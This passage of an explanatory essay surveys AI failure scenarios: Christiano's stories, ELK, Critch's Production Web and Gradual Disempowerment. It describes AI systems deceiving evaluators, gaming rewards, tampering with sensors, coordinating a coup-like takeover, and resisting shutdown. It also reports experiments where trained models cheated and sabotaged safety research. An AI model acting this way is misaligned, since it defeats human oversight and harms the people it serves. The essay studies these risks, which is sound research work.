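Ngo found it hard to picture a system that deceives its evaluators in this way for years without also deciding to take over the world. Christiano didn't draw a sharp line between the two either. A system that aims to do well on its evaluation might care about the rater's opinion, the record of that opinion or the sensor that feeds the record. In each case, the most reliable way to secure it is ultimately to control as much as possible. He wrote that this, taken far enough, turns into the influence-seeking of Part II.

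A commenter in a later discussion argued that Part I threatens humanity's future only if AI systems seek power, and went through Clarke's five mechanisms. In the commenter's view, bad incentives and ambiguity are problems today, but without AI systems that seek power there is no reason to expect them to become much worse over the next few centuries. If companies capture their regulators and use AI for bad ends, the problem is the companies' values, and aligning AI with its users won't help. Dependency explains why people can't give up AI, but not why they can't improve it, as YouTube did when it changed its recommendation algorithm from maximizing clicks to learning from human feedback. The remaining mechanism, opposition from the AI systems themselves, is a form of power-seeking.

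Christiano largely agreed with this argument, and in his reply he called the catastrophic versions of Part I a subset or a different framing of misaligned power-seeking. Without power-seeking, he said, the bias towards measurable goals might still keep people from using AI to improve things like governance. He compared that to the failures of the education system, and called it a missed opportunity more than a threat to humanity's survival or future.

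Many readers have valued Part I as a story in which no human or machine has to want power. If Christiano is right, that reading fits only the early years, before people try to take back control. Whatever resists them at that point need not want power for its own sake. For example, a lender's AI system that blocks a new law because it would lower profits is already seeking power in the relevant sense.

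However, the commenter's argument assumes that people can still identify and fix what is wrong with the systems, which Part I denies. If nobody could ever tell that the city's remaining 150 answers were false, they would stay in place without any resistance. YouTube could improve its algorithm because people had seen what was wrong with clicks. A permanent whimper without power-seeking is therefore possible in principle, but people would have to permanently lose the ability to judge outcomes, which is much more than being confused for a few decades.

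Another participant in these debates instead asked why a story about scheming machines was needed when human feedback already rewards actions that fool people. On this view, AI systems that deceive people in ways that gain power will tend to make more money, and companies will deploy more of them, whether or not any system intends this. Power-seeking would then result from getting what you measure.

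*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo co-wrote, combines the two worries in one hypothesis, each step of which could fail. Developers reward the wrong thing by mistake, and systems that understand their own situation, including how people train them, learn to exploit those mistakes. The systems also develop goals that apply far beyond the training tasks, and such broad goals give them reasons to seek power.

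### Experiments on what carries over

Researchers can train a language model to game a check and then test whether its other behaviour changes. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained several models on more than a thousand examples of harmless gaming on small tasks, such as writing poems or simple functions. The models then gamed other kinds of tasks. When they could choose their graders, they preferred those who knew less, as a system would if it had learned to look good to the checker. One model, GPT-4.1, also began to talk about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down, though none of its examples were about power.

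These models copied examples people had written. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model by trial and error. They told it about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from the AI company Anthropic where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, and in about 12% of the attempts they measured, it sabotaged research meant to catch such behavior.

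Further training on ordinary chat made the model behave well in conversations that resembled the training, but it still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks by itself. This is close to what Christiano feared, since the good behavior carried over mainly to situations like those people had checked. Another result gives some support to Ngo's side. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still cheated, but the wider misbehavior mostly disappeared. So what a system carries over depends on how it interprets its training as well as on what people reward, and developers have some control over that interpretation.

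Both experiments started with cheating that the researchers had deliberately made easy, so they don't show how often ordinary training has these effects. In 2026, Wang and Huang proved that a system neglects whatever its evaluators don't cover. Their proof applies very widely, but it assumes that the system responds to its evaluation, which is what Ngo and Christiano were arguing about.

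## Christiano's second story, of 2021, in which people check everything they can

In April 2021 Christiano published a second failure story, again on LessWrong. The AI systems in it try to do whatever people will later judge to be good, as he had told Ngo they might. The people are much more careful than those in Part I. They notice failures, fix them, and check the results with better and better instruments, but they still lose control.

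He didn't present this as the most likely future. In the story, aligning AI is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. If difficulty and competence were unrelated, only 1% to 4% of the futures he had in mind would be this extreme on both. He also thought it quite plausible that everything would be a mess much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud everywhere and people shouting at each other.

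### From understanding to results

The story begins with a boom in which machine learning runs factories, warehouses and shipping, helps to write code, and chooses investments. People make a lot of money, and they can still follow what is going on. American defence officials have no idea what a war would look like, but they are determined not to fall even a few years behind China.

Then the details become too complicated for people to follow. An engineer can no longer say whether a factory design is good, because she doesn't know what the robots in it are doing or why. So people judge by results. Their investment accounts grow, customers like the products, and American cities stay safe in elaborate war games. People have lost much of their causal understanding but still have outcome judgement.

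Judging by results leads to some failures at first. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with new investors' money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy corrupts the communications so that everything there looks fine.

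People fix all three problems. They penalize an adviser if they later discover a fraud, replace false audit figures with corrected ones, and use satellites to check on the city. The AI systems learn that good news today counts for little if something looks wrong next year. People also audit the auditors, and if someone tampers with one camera, a hundred others can record it.

Meanwhile, the factories mostly make parts for other factories. AI systems design machines using calculations that people can verify only by experiment, and academics study the results instead of contributing to the designs. Chief executives can talk as if they understand their companies because AI assistants tell them what to say. Many people are frightened. They could still shut everything down while experts work out what is happening, but a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant. Life is also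 improving, with beautiful new homes and excellent products.

At one point, drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without anyone knowing who sent them. New regulations make the attacks traceable before the situation gets too bad. Nobody understands how the regulations or the surveillance behind them work, but people can see that there are many more cameras and that they themselves are safe. Detection succeeds here, since people notice a danger and remove it. But AI systems built and maintain the solution, so people now depend on systems they can't check.

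### When warnings stop meaning anything

For a while, AI watchdogs can explain why some change is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Later, people can no longer tell real warnings from bogus ones. A watchdog trained to find frightening stories will always find some. When people investigate a problem, one auditor says there is none, and a more sceptical one always says there is a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Inspectors who take a factory apart find vast numbers of components and can't tell what they are for. To learn whether the factory makes household goods or weapons, they have to ask another AI system, which has been trained to make sure that nothing ever causes trouble.

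By this stage, the reports would be the same whether the world was good or only looked good. Eventually the machines break into the sensors, seize the data centres, and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano told a commenter that people would most likely die as a side effect, or else survive, happy but powerless, on a negligible share of the machines' resources.

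The experts in the story aren't surprised, because they never had a reliable method for building better sensors. AI systems could use existing sensors to design new ones, but only by optimizing something people could already measure. To extend what they could measure, people had to think of new ideas and recognize which ones were good, and by the end they were hopelessly slow compared with the machines. This gives the understanding step in Part I a clearer basis, because improving a measure takes judgement that the measure itself can't supply.

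### How the second story differs from Part I

| | Part I | The second story |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the measures | Works for a while, then becomes too hard | Fixes every failure that people can see |
| What people experience | Unease, and later manipulation and coercion | Better health, education and happiness by every measure, and some fear |
| How detection fails | Gradually, as the measures drift away from what people want | Completely, when AI systems take over the sensors |
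| The ending | People's influence fades away | People are dead or powerless |

Christiano had told Shulman in 2019 that overt sensor tampering was one of the easier problems and would come late. In the second story it does come late, after people have dealt with the easier problems. But later in 2021 he told Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, that by default he still pictured a quieter failure, in which the world gradually drifts off course while people have "less and less idea what's going on". He compared humanity to someone who is very rich on paper but whose orders never lead to anything, and who can't find out whom to hold accountable.

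The second story also answers the detection objection. Christiano accepts that people will notice every harm that shows up on camera, in a forecast or in a later report. AI systems therefore learn to avoid all these harms. A harmful plan can get through only if nobody ever reports a problem, and the surest way to achieve that is to control the reports.

In the AXRP interview, he explained this with an employee who cares only about getting good performance reviews. Such an employee can do a lot of useful work. If he fakes a week's results, his manager can start judging each week's work a month later, and the faking stops. Suppose that an AI system managing an investment fund has three ways to cheat:

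| How long investors wait before judging | Ponzi scheme, which collapses after 3 months | Bribing an auditor, which comes out after 10 months | Taking permanent control of the fund's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Pays off | Pays off | Pays off |
| 6 months | Doesn't pay | Pays off | Pays off |
| 2 years | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays off |

Each longer wait ends one kind of fraud, and after the last change the investors discover none. Their experience suggests that waiting longer always works. But the remaining kind of fraud leaves them unable to object, because they either never find out about it or find out only after they have lost control of the reviews.

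Filan asked why people would rely on a fix that so predictably leaves room for disaster. Christiano thought relying on it wouldn't look foolish at the time. The systems would have behaved well for years, and it would be very hard to establish whether they could do irreversible damage. Worried people would have nothing specific to ask for, except that everyone give up something valuable, and others would reply that a less careful rival would go ahead anyway.

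This reply undermines arguments from a good safety record, because we would see the same record of fixed failures whether the method will keep working or is about to fail. But the reply doesn't show that AI systems will ever be able to take permanent control of the records, which is only an assumption in the last column of the table.

### What has to go wrong

The takeover has to be incomprehensible as well as secret. A commenter asked why an inspector AI couldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras. Christiano agreed that people would train systems to do this if they could understand the evidence. So the plan must not look clearly bad, even after someone has pointed out every catch in it. It might depend on tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or on interactions between computer systems that would be prohibitively expensive to test. He called this one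 of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his own expectations.

Another commenter doubted that the technology would become so opaque, because somebody understands each layer of today's complicated systems, and people would still have reports on each design's cost and performance. Someone else added that an AI system would have few ways to hide a machine gun in a car's steering wheel. Christiano thought that whether people would keep understanding each layer was "the key question". Relying on reports about outcomes scared him, because they reveal little about a danger that hasn't yet caused harm. He also thought that efforts to reduce near misses might turn them into full catastrophes.

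The commenters are probably right about steering wheels, which do a simple job and which anyone can take apart. Their argument is weaker for software that controls thousands of factories, or for AI systems that design other AI systems, because inspecting each part may not show what the parts will do together.

The story also requires every AI system to care about how things will look to people in hindsight. Christiano considered this one of the story's least realistic parts. If the systems cared only about their own reward records, or had unrelated goals and behaved well to gain power, he expected failure to come somewhat earlier. They might not need to corrupt all the sensors, so better sensors would help people less, though he thought researchers would have more ways to prevent failure by technical means.

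The story also depends on events moving fast. Christiano guessed that going from a fairly strange world to explosive technological growth would take between 3 and 30 years, and he set the story near the fast end. With much more time, people might solve the problem. But he didn't think enhancing human intelligence would add many years. If explosive growth arrived in 2045 and the failure would otherwise come in 2040, people couldn't postpone the failure for long, though they might think faster in the meantime.

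Wei Dai thought other disasters would come first, such as the collective insanity from AI-powered propaganda that he had raised in 2019. Christiano answered that a defender's AI could filter messages. An attacker who chooses a message for its effect on someone has to predict that effect, and an equally capable defender can predict it too. Wei Dai pointed out that this is harder with philosophical or moral arguments, where nobody can reliably identify an error. Christiano expected people to leave most such arguments until after the dangerous period. If Wei Dai is right, people would lose outcome judgement well before the sensors failed, and the second story would become more like Part I.

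The story also requires countries to keep going with AI. One commenter suggested using AI negotiators to broker an international halt while people could still shut everything down. Christiano said that this wasn't infeasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the failure. Rohin Shah also thought that the story would stop being plausible if people became much better at either coordination or alignment. Andrew Critch, whose own story had prompted Christiano to post his, asked whether the fault lay in each machine or in the system as a whole. Christiano answered that every machine was misaligned.

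### Domains that nobody understands

Christiano returned to this kind of world in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk whose transcript the research organization FAR.AI published without a date. He said the most likely disasters don't involve a single AI system outwitting a world run by people. He pictured a world in which very few people understand the most important domains, and AI systems do most of the work of detecting and correcting bad behavior by other AI systems. The less people understand about how an AI system makes decisions, the more they have to train it on results.

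Someone in the audience objected that people already don't understand most of what goes on around them, and asked why this should make such a difference. Christiano agreed that he couldn't explain what happens in an Amazon warehouse, and said he trusts that somebody had reasons for running it that way. He didn't think it inherently bad if only AI systems understood something. He said the change is that "there is no human who knows what's going on". When a warehouse goes wrong today, a court can call the manager as a witness, but in the world he described it would have to rely on AI systems to explain the actions of other AI systems.

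A listener suggested that humanity was already in this position, since a failure of the power grid could kill a large share of the population. Christiano agreed that this was plausible, but he thought people would probably be all right if every system trained with deep learning turned against them at that moment. The danger comes from depending on machines that could act against people and might all do so at once.

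He also explained why the AI systems might act together. As long as people can correct any single system, one that seizes its own server gains nothing, because people will take the server back. Once the systems could win by acting jointly, each would benefit from joining in if it expected the others to, as in a coup. A war or a series of strange failures might convince enough of them that it was time to act. Without some such mechanism, the second story would fail, because a few systems would act early and expose the others.

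People might make this worse by penalizing small failures, because a system may learn to avoid only the failures people can punish. Christiano thought that if the danger was real, convincing demonstrations of it would probably appear in laboratories first, but he wasn't sure people would act on them. He didn't expect anyone to abandon language models just because one had threatened to murder a user's family. He described his conclusions as somewhat speculative and put their likelihood in the "tens of percent".

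### The diamond and the camera

At the end of 2021, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the central difficulty of the second story into a research problem. The report was written for the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano then worked. Its example is a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it.

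The AI system works much like the design that Shulman quoted in 2019. A model predicts what a camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose predicted video people would rate highly. The chosen actions may stop a thief, but they may instead replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there.

The prediction model must somehow represent the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict what a hacked camera would show. So Christiano and colleagues proposed asking it whether the diamond is still in the room. With an honest answer, the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. This would restore people's outcome judgement without requiring system understanding.

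The obvious method is to add a "reporter" to the model, train it to answer questions in cases where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases. But it could learn to answer in two ways. A *direct translator* takes what the prediction model knows about the room and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. Asked whether the diamond is in the vault, they would answer as follows:

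| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in front of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens, which people notice | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake | No | Yes |

People can provide reliable training answers only for the first three rows, where both reporters do equally well, and not for the fourth, which is the one that matters. The city's engineering adviser in the previous section posed the same difficulty. Here too, any mistakes in the training answers would favour the reporter that copies people's beliefs.

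### Why explanations may lag behind predictions

Christiano and colleagues approached the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a case where it would fail. A single coherent case is enough to reject a method, however unlikely the case is.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results truthfully. If the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could find, the operator may use one that the observers don't check. A reporter that copied the observers would get the answer wrong. But the breaker can imagine a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100. That reporter would pass this test and still miss a weakness that depends on physics no person understands.

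The builder can then use AI to teach people the missing physics, which is essentially how Shah thought people would keep up in Part I. Christiano and colleagues granted that these AI teachers might be perfectly honest, but worried that training a system to explain something may cost much more than training one to predict it. For example, a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does might well cost much more to train than a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

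This is the best reason Christiano gave for believing the understanding step, which he had only asserted in 2019. AI can improve human reasoning every year and still leave people further behind if prediction improves faster. A company that insisted on explanations would then lose ground to one that accepted good results without them. He and his co-authors showed only that this could happen, and they acknowledged that explanations might be the more efficient way to learn some kinds of knowledge.

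A third proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. But the best model may not include the idea of a diamond. It might, for example, track only what is at each point in space. People could then predict the video extremely well and still not know how to tell from the model whether the diamond was there.

Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a method exists that works in every case. According to the report, some optimists expected honest answers to be easy to get, and others hoped to manage with weaker AI systems until those had helped solve the problem. Its authors had met nobody willing to leave the problem unsolved if it turned out to be real. Leaving it unsolved would mean not knowing whether a factory in Tanzania was building tiny drones to kill everyone.

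They were looking for honest answers only to straightforward questions about the world. Such answers would still help against the quieter failure that Christiano described in 2019. The people in the invented town could ask whether their shareholder votes still changed what the companies did. But they would have to think of the question, and an honest reporter wouldn't volunteer information about a danger that the people had no concepts to describe.

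### More cameras

A practical owner might install more cameras that monitor each other. Christiano and colleagues approved of this but didn't want to rely on it. It might stop working against a sufficiently capable system, and they considered it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. An inspector who visits the vault counts as one more sensor. In the worst case, AI systems would incapacitate the inspector and write the report themselves.

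The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* makes a stronger case for better sensors. A human rebellion that left no trace would be almost unimaginable today. People could also use AI to find weaknesses in the sensors, and they could reject any plan whose records looked avoidably suspicious, even without proof of tampering. But AI systems that successfully took over could erase the records afterwards. And if all the most capable AI systems would tamper given the chance, people would be safe only while the balance of power favoured the defenders. The post warns that repeatedly improving the sensors could lead to a long period of good behaviour and then a sudden catastrophe, as in the second story.

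The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* also describes another way the center hoped to detect tampering. A hundred cameras normally agree because they are all filming the same diamond, but after tampering they agree because someone designed the false pictures to match. Researchers might be able to tell these two mechanisms apart inside the prediction model, even though the predicted videos look the same.

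It isn't certain that they always can. The post illustrates this with an old test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, one chooses a smaller number *a* and divides *a*ⁿ by *n*. The number passes if the remainder is *a*. With *a* = 2, the number 7 passes, since 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2. The number 9 fails, since 2⁹ is 512, which leaves 8. Every prime passes for every *a*, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes by coincidence, because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560, one less than 561.

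Someone who knew only this test would think 561 was prime. Similarly, a prediction model might predict good-looking videos in both the honest and the tampered case without containing anything that separates the two. Better tests for primes exist, so the two mechanisms in this example can be told apart, but mathematicians had the weaker test long before they found the better ones. The post's author gave about a 20% chance that different mechanisms can always be told apart in a way that would rule out sensor tampering.

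### Where the work stands in 2026

Soon after the 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* called the problem unsolved in the worst case. According to Longterm Wiki, the center now tries to produce formal explanations of how neural networks behave, as part of the broader agenda it set out in the 2021 report.

Experiments on language models have been more encouraging. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple statistical readings of the models' internal activity usually recovered the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies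 that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to expose the secret was to write the opening words of a reply and have the model continue it.

These results show that researchers can often recover what a model knows when its answers are false. But the researchers had planted the errors and secrets themselves, so they could check whether a method had worked, which the owner of the diamond can't do. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also points out that researchers had tested the earlier methods on models that weren't built to resist them. A capable system that benefits from hiding a theft may be a much harder case.

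*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) builds on the distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator. During training, developers tell the model how good its evaluator is, from poor to excellent. When they later use the model, they ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were checking its work. This could help if the model has learned what better evaluators have in common, but it could still fail if the model has learned only about the evaluators used in training, all of whom were limited by the people and tools available.

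Progress on the problem is itself hard to measure. In a 2026 post about using AI to automate alignment research, Anthropic chose to study tasks such as reducing deception, partly because they have public benchmarks. It contrasted these with tasks that are hard to supervise, including eliciting latent knowledge. Starting with the benchmarked tasks is sensible, but if automated research advances fastest where success is easy to score, it will reproduce the imbalance that Christiano described in Part I.

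## Later accounts of gradual loss of influence, 2021 to 2026

On 31 March 2021, a week before Christiano posted his second story, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It describes how humanity could die out because of AI without any single person, company or AI system being the cause. The aims of individual machines hardly matter in Critch's stories, whereas every machine in Christiano's has the wrong aim.

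### The Production Web

The main story begins with software that can read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find it can supervise their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it, and some even replace their chief executives with it. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other. Within a few years they replace almost all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Critch calls this network of companies the Production Web.

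People benefit at first, because the companies sell them many goods at very low prices. Regulators struggle to work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply. Auditors learn little, because the companies found human-run banks too slow and switched to digital currencies, which leave no paper trail that people can follow. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

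By then people no longer understand how the system works, but they can still see that the goods are cheap. Courts rely on much the same evidence. Critch points out that US-style competition law judges companies by consumer welfare, which makes harm very hard to prove while companies keep supplying goods. Consumer welfare has become a measurable proxy that no longer captures what people care about.

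Unlike in Part I, everyone eventually realizes "with collective certainty" that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer live. Critch doesn't say what convinces everyone, although Christiano thought people might never be convinced.

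In another version, some people object much earlier. Regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how this benefits society, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules too, or lose importance. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments find they can't do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who needs them to survive. The detection objection is correct that these citizens would notice and complain, but their complaints don't save them.

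A third version takes about two years, and its AI-run organizations do much more to influence what people believe. They run anonymous news sites, give people houses, and hand out cars and yachts to discourage homeowners from supporting regulation. Only well-connected executives and some government agencies notice how much of the economy these organizations influence. Governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because the change looks beneficial.

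The order of events also differs between versions, with managers losing their jobs first in one and engineers in another, but the ending is the same. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. He calls this pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process". His collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, wrote that market roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than the choices of particular companies. If so, a board that understood its own company perfectly and slowed it down would change little, because another company would take its place.

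### The machines or the competition between them

Critch asked Christiano which machines in the second story were misaligned, since he suspected that other researchers expected too much from alignment. Christiano said they all were, because they make choices that they can easily predict their users would reject. For example, the financial adviser can predict that its client will be unhappy when the Ponzi scheme comes to light. None of the watchdogs honestly explains what is going on. An aligned watchdog would tell people how the sensors were likely to fail and how to prevent it.

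Christiano thought that intent alignment would also be enough to prevent the Production Web, though not every danger from AI. He argued that if the systems running the companies really served the shareholders, they would recognize that events were heading toward a bad outcome for people and would coordinate to avoid it.

Critch saw the two explanations as complementary, in the way that chemistry and biology both explain the human body. Developers could give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, and governments could reduce competitive pressure. He thought both measures were valuable and arguably necessary.

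His stories can't settle the dispute because they contain both faults. The companies' real objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that training produced and nobody chose. To show that competition alone is enough to make people lose control, he would need a story in which they lose it even though every system tells its owners the truth and does what they want.

In such a story, an honest AI adviser might tell a company's board that the shareholders will lose control within ten years if the company fully automates, but that it will go bankrupt in three if it alone holds back. The board understands this and still automates. Christiano would reply that the adviser should then help the board reach an agreement with its rivals. The dispute therefore depends largely on how hard such agreements are to make and enforce, which neither side knew.

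### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and five colleagues published in January 2025, is closer to Critch's view. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improves gradually and no AI system tries to seize power. They also think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this, a claim they repeat in the conference version, *Position*.

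People influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, for example when they vote, strike or boycott a company. But they also have influence because none of the three can function without them. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output and consumer spending about 70%, so companies have to employ people and sell them things they want. Governments need people to pay taxes, and even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. Culture also depends on people, because an ideology that destroys the communities that believe in it eventually runs out of believers.

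AI could remove these constraints by doing the work. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. For example, a hypothetical country might collect 100 units of tax a year, 70 of them from wages. A year-long strike by half the workforce would cost the government 35% of its revenue. If the country collected 300 units after automation, with only 15 from wages, the same strike would cost it 2.5%. The strikers would have lost most of their bargaining power, even if they understood the situation completely.

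This helps explain why institutions that nobody understood in detail have still served people fairly well. A factory owner in 1900 had to pay workers enough to keep them, whether or not anyone understood the economy. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, past successes are weaker evidence for the detection objection than they seem, because some may have come from institutions' need for people rather than from people's ability to notice and correct mistakes.

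### Where understanding comes in

Kulveit and colleagues discuss comprehension and measurement in several places. They don't classify the role of lost understanding themselves, so the last column of this table is an interpretation:

| Subject | What they think could happen | Role of lost understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI workers | The work is too fast, large and complex for people to oversee | Aggravating factor, because a safeguard fails |
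| Economic figures | GDP keeps growing and hides the shift in economic power | Aggravating factor, because people are slower to worry |
| Human skills | People stop learning skills that AI may soon replace | By-product, which then speeds up the replacement |
| Culture | AI systems shape how people see the world, and new kinds of manipulation spread before people learn to resist them | By-product, which then makes resistance harder |
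| Government | Citizens can't follow decisions, and officials need more AI to review what AI has done | Aggravating factor |
| Markets and law at a late stage | People can't make informed economic decisions or deal with the law without AI | Cause of the final loss of influence, though automation produced it |

A lack of understanding matters in every row but doesn't start the process in any of them. In Part I, people lose control because they can no longer repair the proxies. In this account, institutions stop depending on people, and confusion then makes it harder for people to defend themselves.

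"Gradual Disempowerment" cites Christiano's 2019 post twice. It first cites the post to support the claim that people won't be able to supervise AI workers, which is close to the understanding step in Christiano's story. Later, in a review of earlier research, Kulveit and colleagues quote the post on getting what we can measure and on influence-seeking patterns. They present it as an argument that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. That fits Part I of the post, but Part II ends in a sudden breakdown, which the passage they quote mentions. They leave out the post's claim that repairs become too hard.

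They also ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer "not necessarily". Their main reason is that pressure spreads from one institution to another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. A sensible response can also shift the problem elsewhere. If people see wages collapse and the state starts paying everyone an income, they are better off, but the state gains economic power over them and they depend more on it continuing to serve them.

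Kulveit and colleagues warn in their conclusion, however, that some harms may be hard to recognize in advance. In that case, people would lose outcome judgement as well.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) proposes detecting the decline in human influence by tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough proxy for whether people can understand it. The paper acknowledges that there is often no outside standard to check such figures against. Like other measurable proxies, they could also be gamed. For example, a government that wanted its laws to look simple could pass short ones and let an AI system fill in the details.

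### One welfare agency in three stories

An imaginary case makes the differences easier to see. A government agency helps families pay their rent, and 100,000 families qualify. An AI system takes over from the staff and cuts the average wait for a decision from 30 days to two.

In the Part I version, the ministry scores the system on speed and on how satisfied applicants say they are. Complicated cases are slow and lead to complaints, so the system learns to ask questions that make families with such cases give up. Only 60,000 families apply, but nearly all of them are satisfied. If the ministry discovered this, it could start counting the families who qualify but get nothing. For Part I to happen, later tricks would have to be much harder to find and correct.

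In the Production Web version, the agency's system buys payment, housing and fraud-checking services from automated companies, whose systems also trade with each other. Every contract lowers the cost per family. After some years nobody can trace what happens between the agency and the landlord, and no human staff remain who could do the work. A minister who wanted to end the arrangement would have to let the payments stop.

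In the version based on *Gradual Disempowerment*, all 100,000 families get the right amount on time, and the figures are accurate. But most people no longer work, and the government gets its revenue from AI companies. Ten years later it halves the payments after an open debate. The families understand exactly what has happened, but they can't threaten to stop working or paying taxes.

| | Part I | Production Web | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
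|---|---|---|---|
| What officials measure | Speed and applicants' satisfaction | Cost per family | Coverage, speed and errors |
| Who understands the agency | The staff at first, later nobody | Nobody can follow all the contracts | Possibly everyone |
| Who could stop the harm | The ministry, if it can see it | Governments acting together before they depend on the companies | Ministers, who have little reason to |
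| What happens if everyone understands | People correct the score, unless AI systems resist | People want to leave but can't manage without the companies | Families know that they depend on goodwill |

Full understanding helps most in the first version and least in the third, but timing matters in all of them. If the families in the third version had foreseen the cut while the economy still needed their work, they could have demanded a constitutional right to the payments, or shares in the AI companies. They couldn't have foreseen it through outcome judgement, because the results were good until the cut. They would have needed system understanding to see that their position was weakening.

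### Would anyone warn the people in charge?

An obvious weakness of the third version is that ministers and company owners still have power. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, argues that power is likely to become concentrated among a few people rather than be lost by everyone. Shareholders would still own the machines and could have AI invest the income for them. The author found it hard to see how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of AI companies could lose control if AI was aligned, because truthful assistants would tell them what was coming and these people would be few enough to reach an agreement.

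The author also thought that people could respond to problems as they appeared. A gradual decline would give them time to learn how it works, and they could use powerful AI to help. This might be a reason to postpone work on the problem and concentrate on sudden takeovers, which leave no time to react, but only if people keep the power to respond while they are learning. In the welfare example, the families lost that power before they could see any harm.

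Commenters on the 2025 paper had already discussed whether good advice from AI systems would be enough to prevent disempowerment. One commenter expected people to ask AI systems where a form of government would lead, and to choose another if the answer was total disempowerment. The commenter argued that leaders wouldn't need to agree with each other or care about humanity, because each would want to protect their own power. A co-author of the paper replied that even prime ministers and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them. The co-author added that an AI adviser might tell a leader that the government needs radical reform but refuse to help with it, because its overseers in that government wouldn't allow it.

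Another participant thought that any organization that paused for human deliberation would lose to rivals whose AI systems could simulate a whole meeting in seconds. The first commenter answered that leaders wouldn't have to approve every decision. They would only have to ask, at some point, whether they were about to lose control. This reply is convincing for a dictator or a majority shareholder, but less so for competing companies, each of which may learn that it is in danger and be unable to escape alone. One author accepted that easy coordination might be enough to save people, but thought that if coordination was difficult, they might lose control even though they saw it coming.

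They also disagreed about how much owners need to understand. One author said that he had little idea what the companies he held shares in were doing, and suspected that many chief executives didn't know most of what happened in theirs. The commenter agreed but pointed out that shareholders still usually get their profits, so judging outcomes can be enough without understanding the system. The commenter also asked why no politician would win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the economy built golden statues to AI. Because nobody could miss starvation, this is a strong objection to the most extreme outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it is weak against the possibility that people live comfortably and no longer decide anything important.

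### People who could know but don't want to

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* then tried to construct the most convincing version of the threat, and found it more plausible than expected. That version requires AI that doesn't seek power but isn't fully aligned either, which the piece considered close to Christiano's whimper.

In this version, companies gain an advantage by using AI systems that pursue worthless goals of their own on the side, and people adopt beliefs that justify this. Some decide that AI is humanity's rightful successor, and others say they don't care what happens in 20 years. Most prefer AI systems that play down the danger. Truthful systems are available at first. Rigorous studies show that the popular ones are less reliable on these questions, but people take the warnings as attacks on their side. Companies gradually stop offering truthful AI on subjects that make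 them look bad. Anyone who wants to know what is happening can find out, but everyone else denies it or denies that it is bad.

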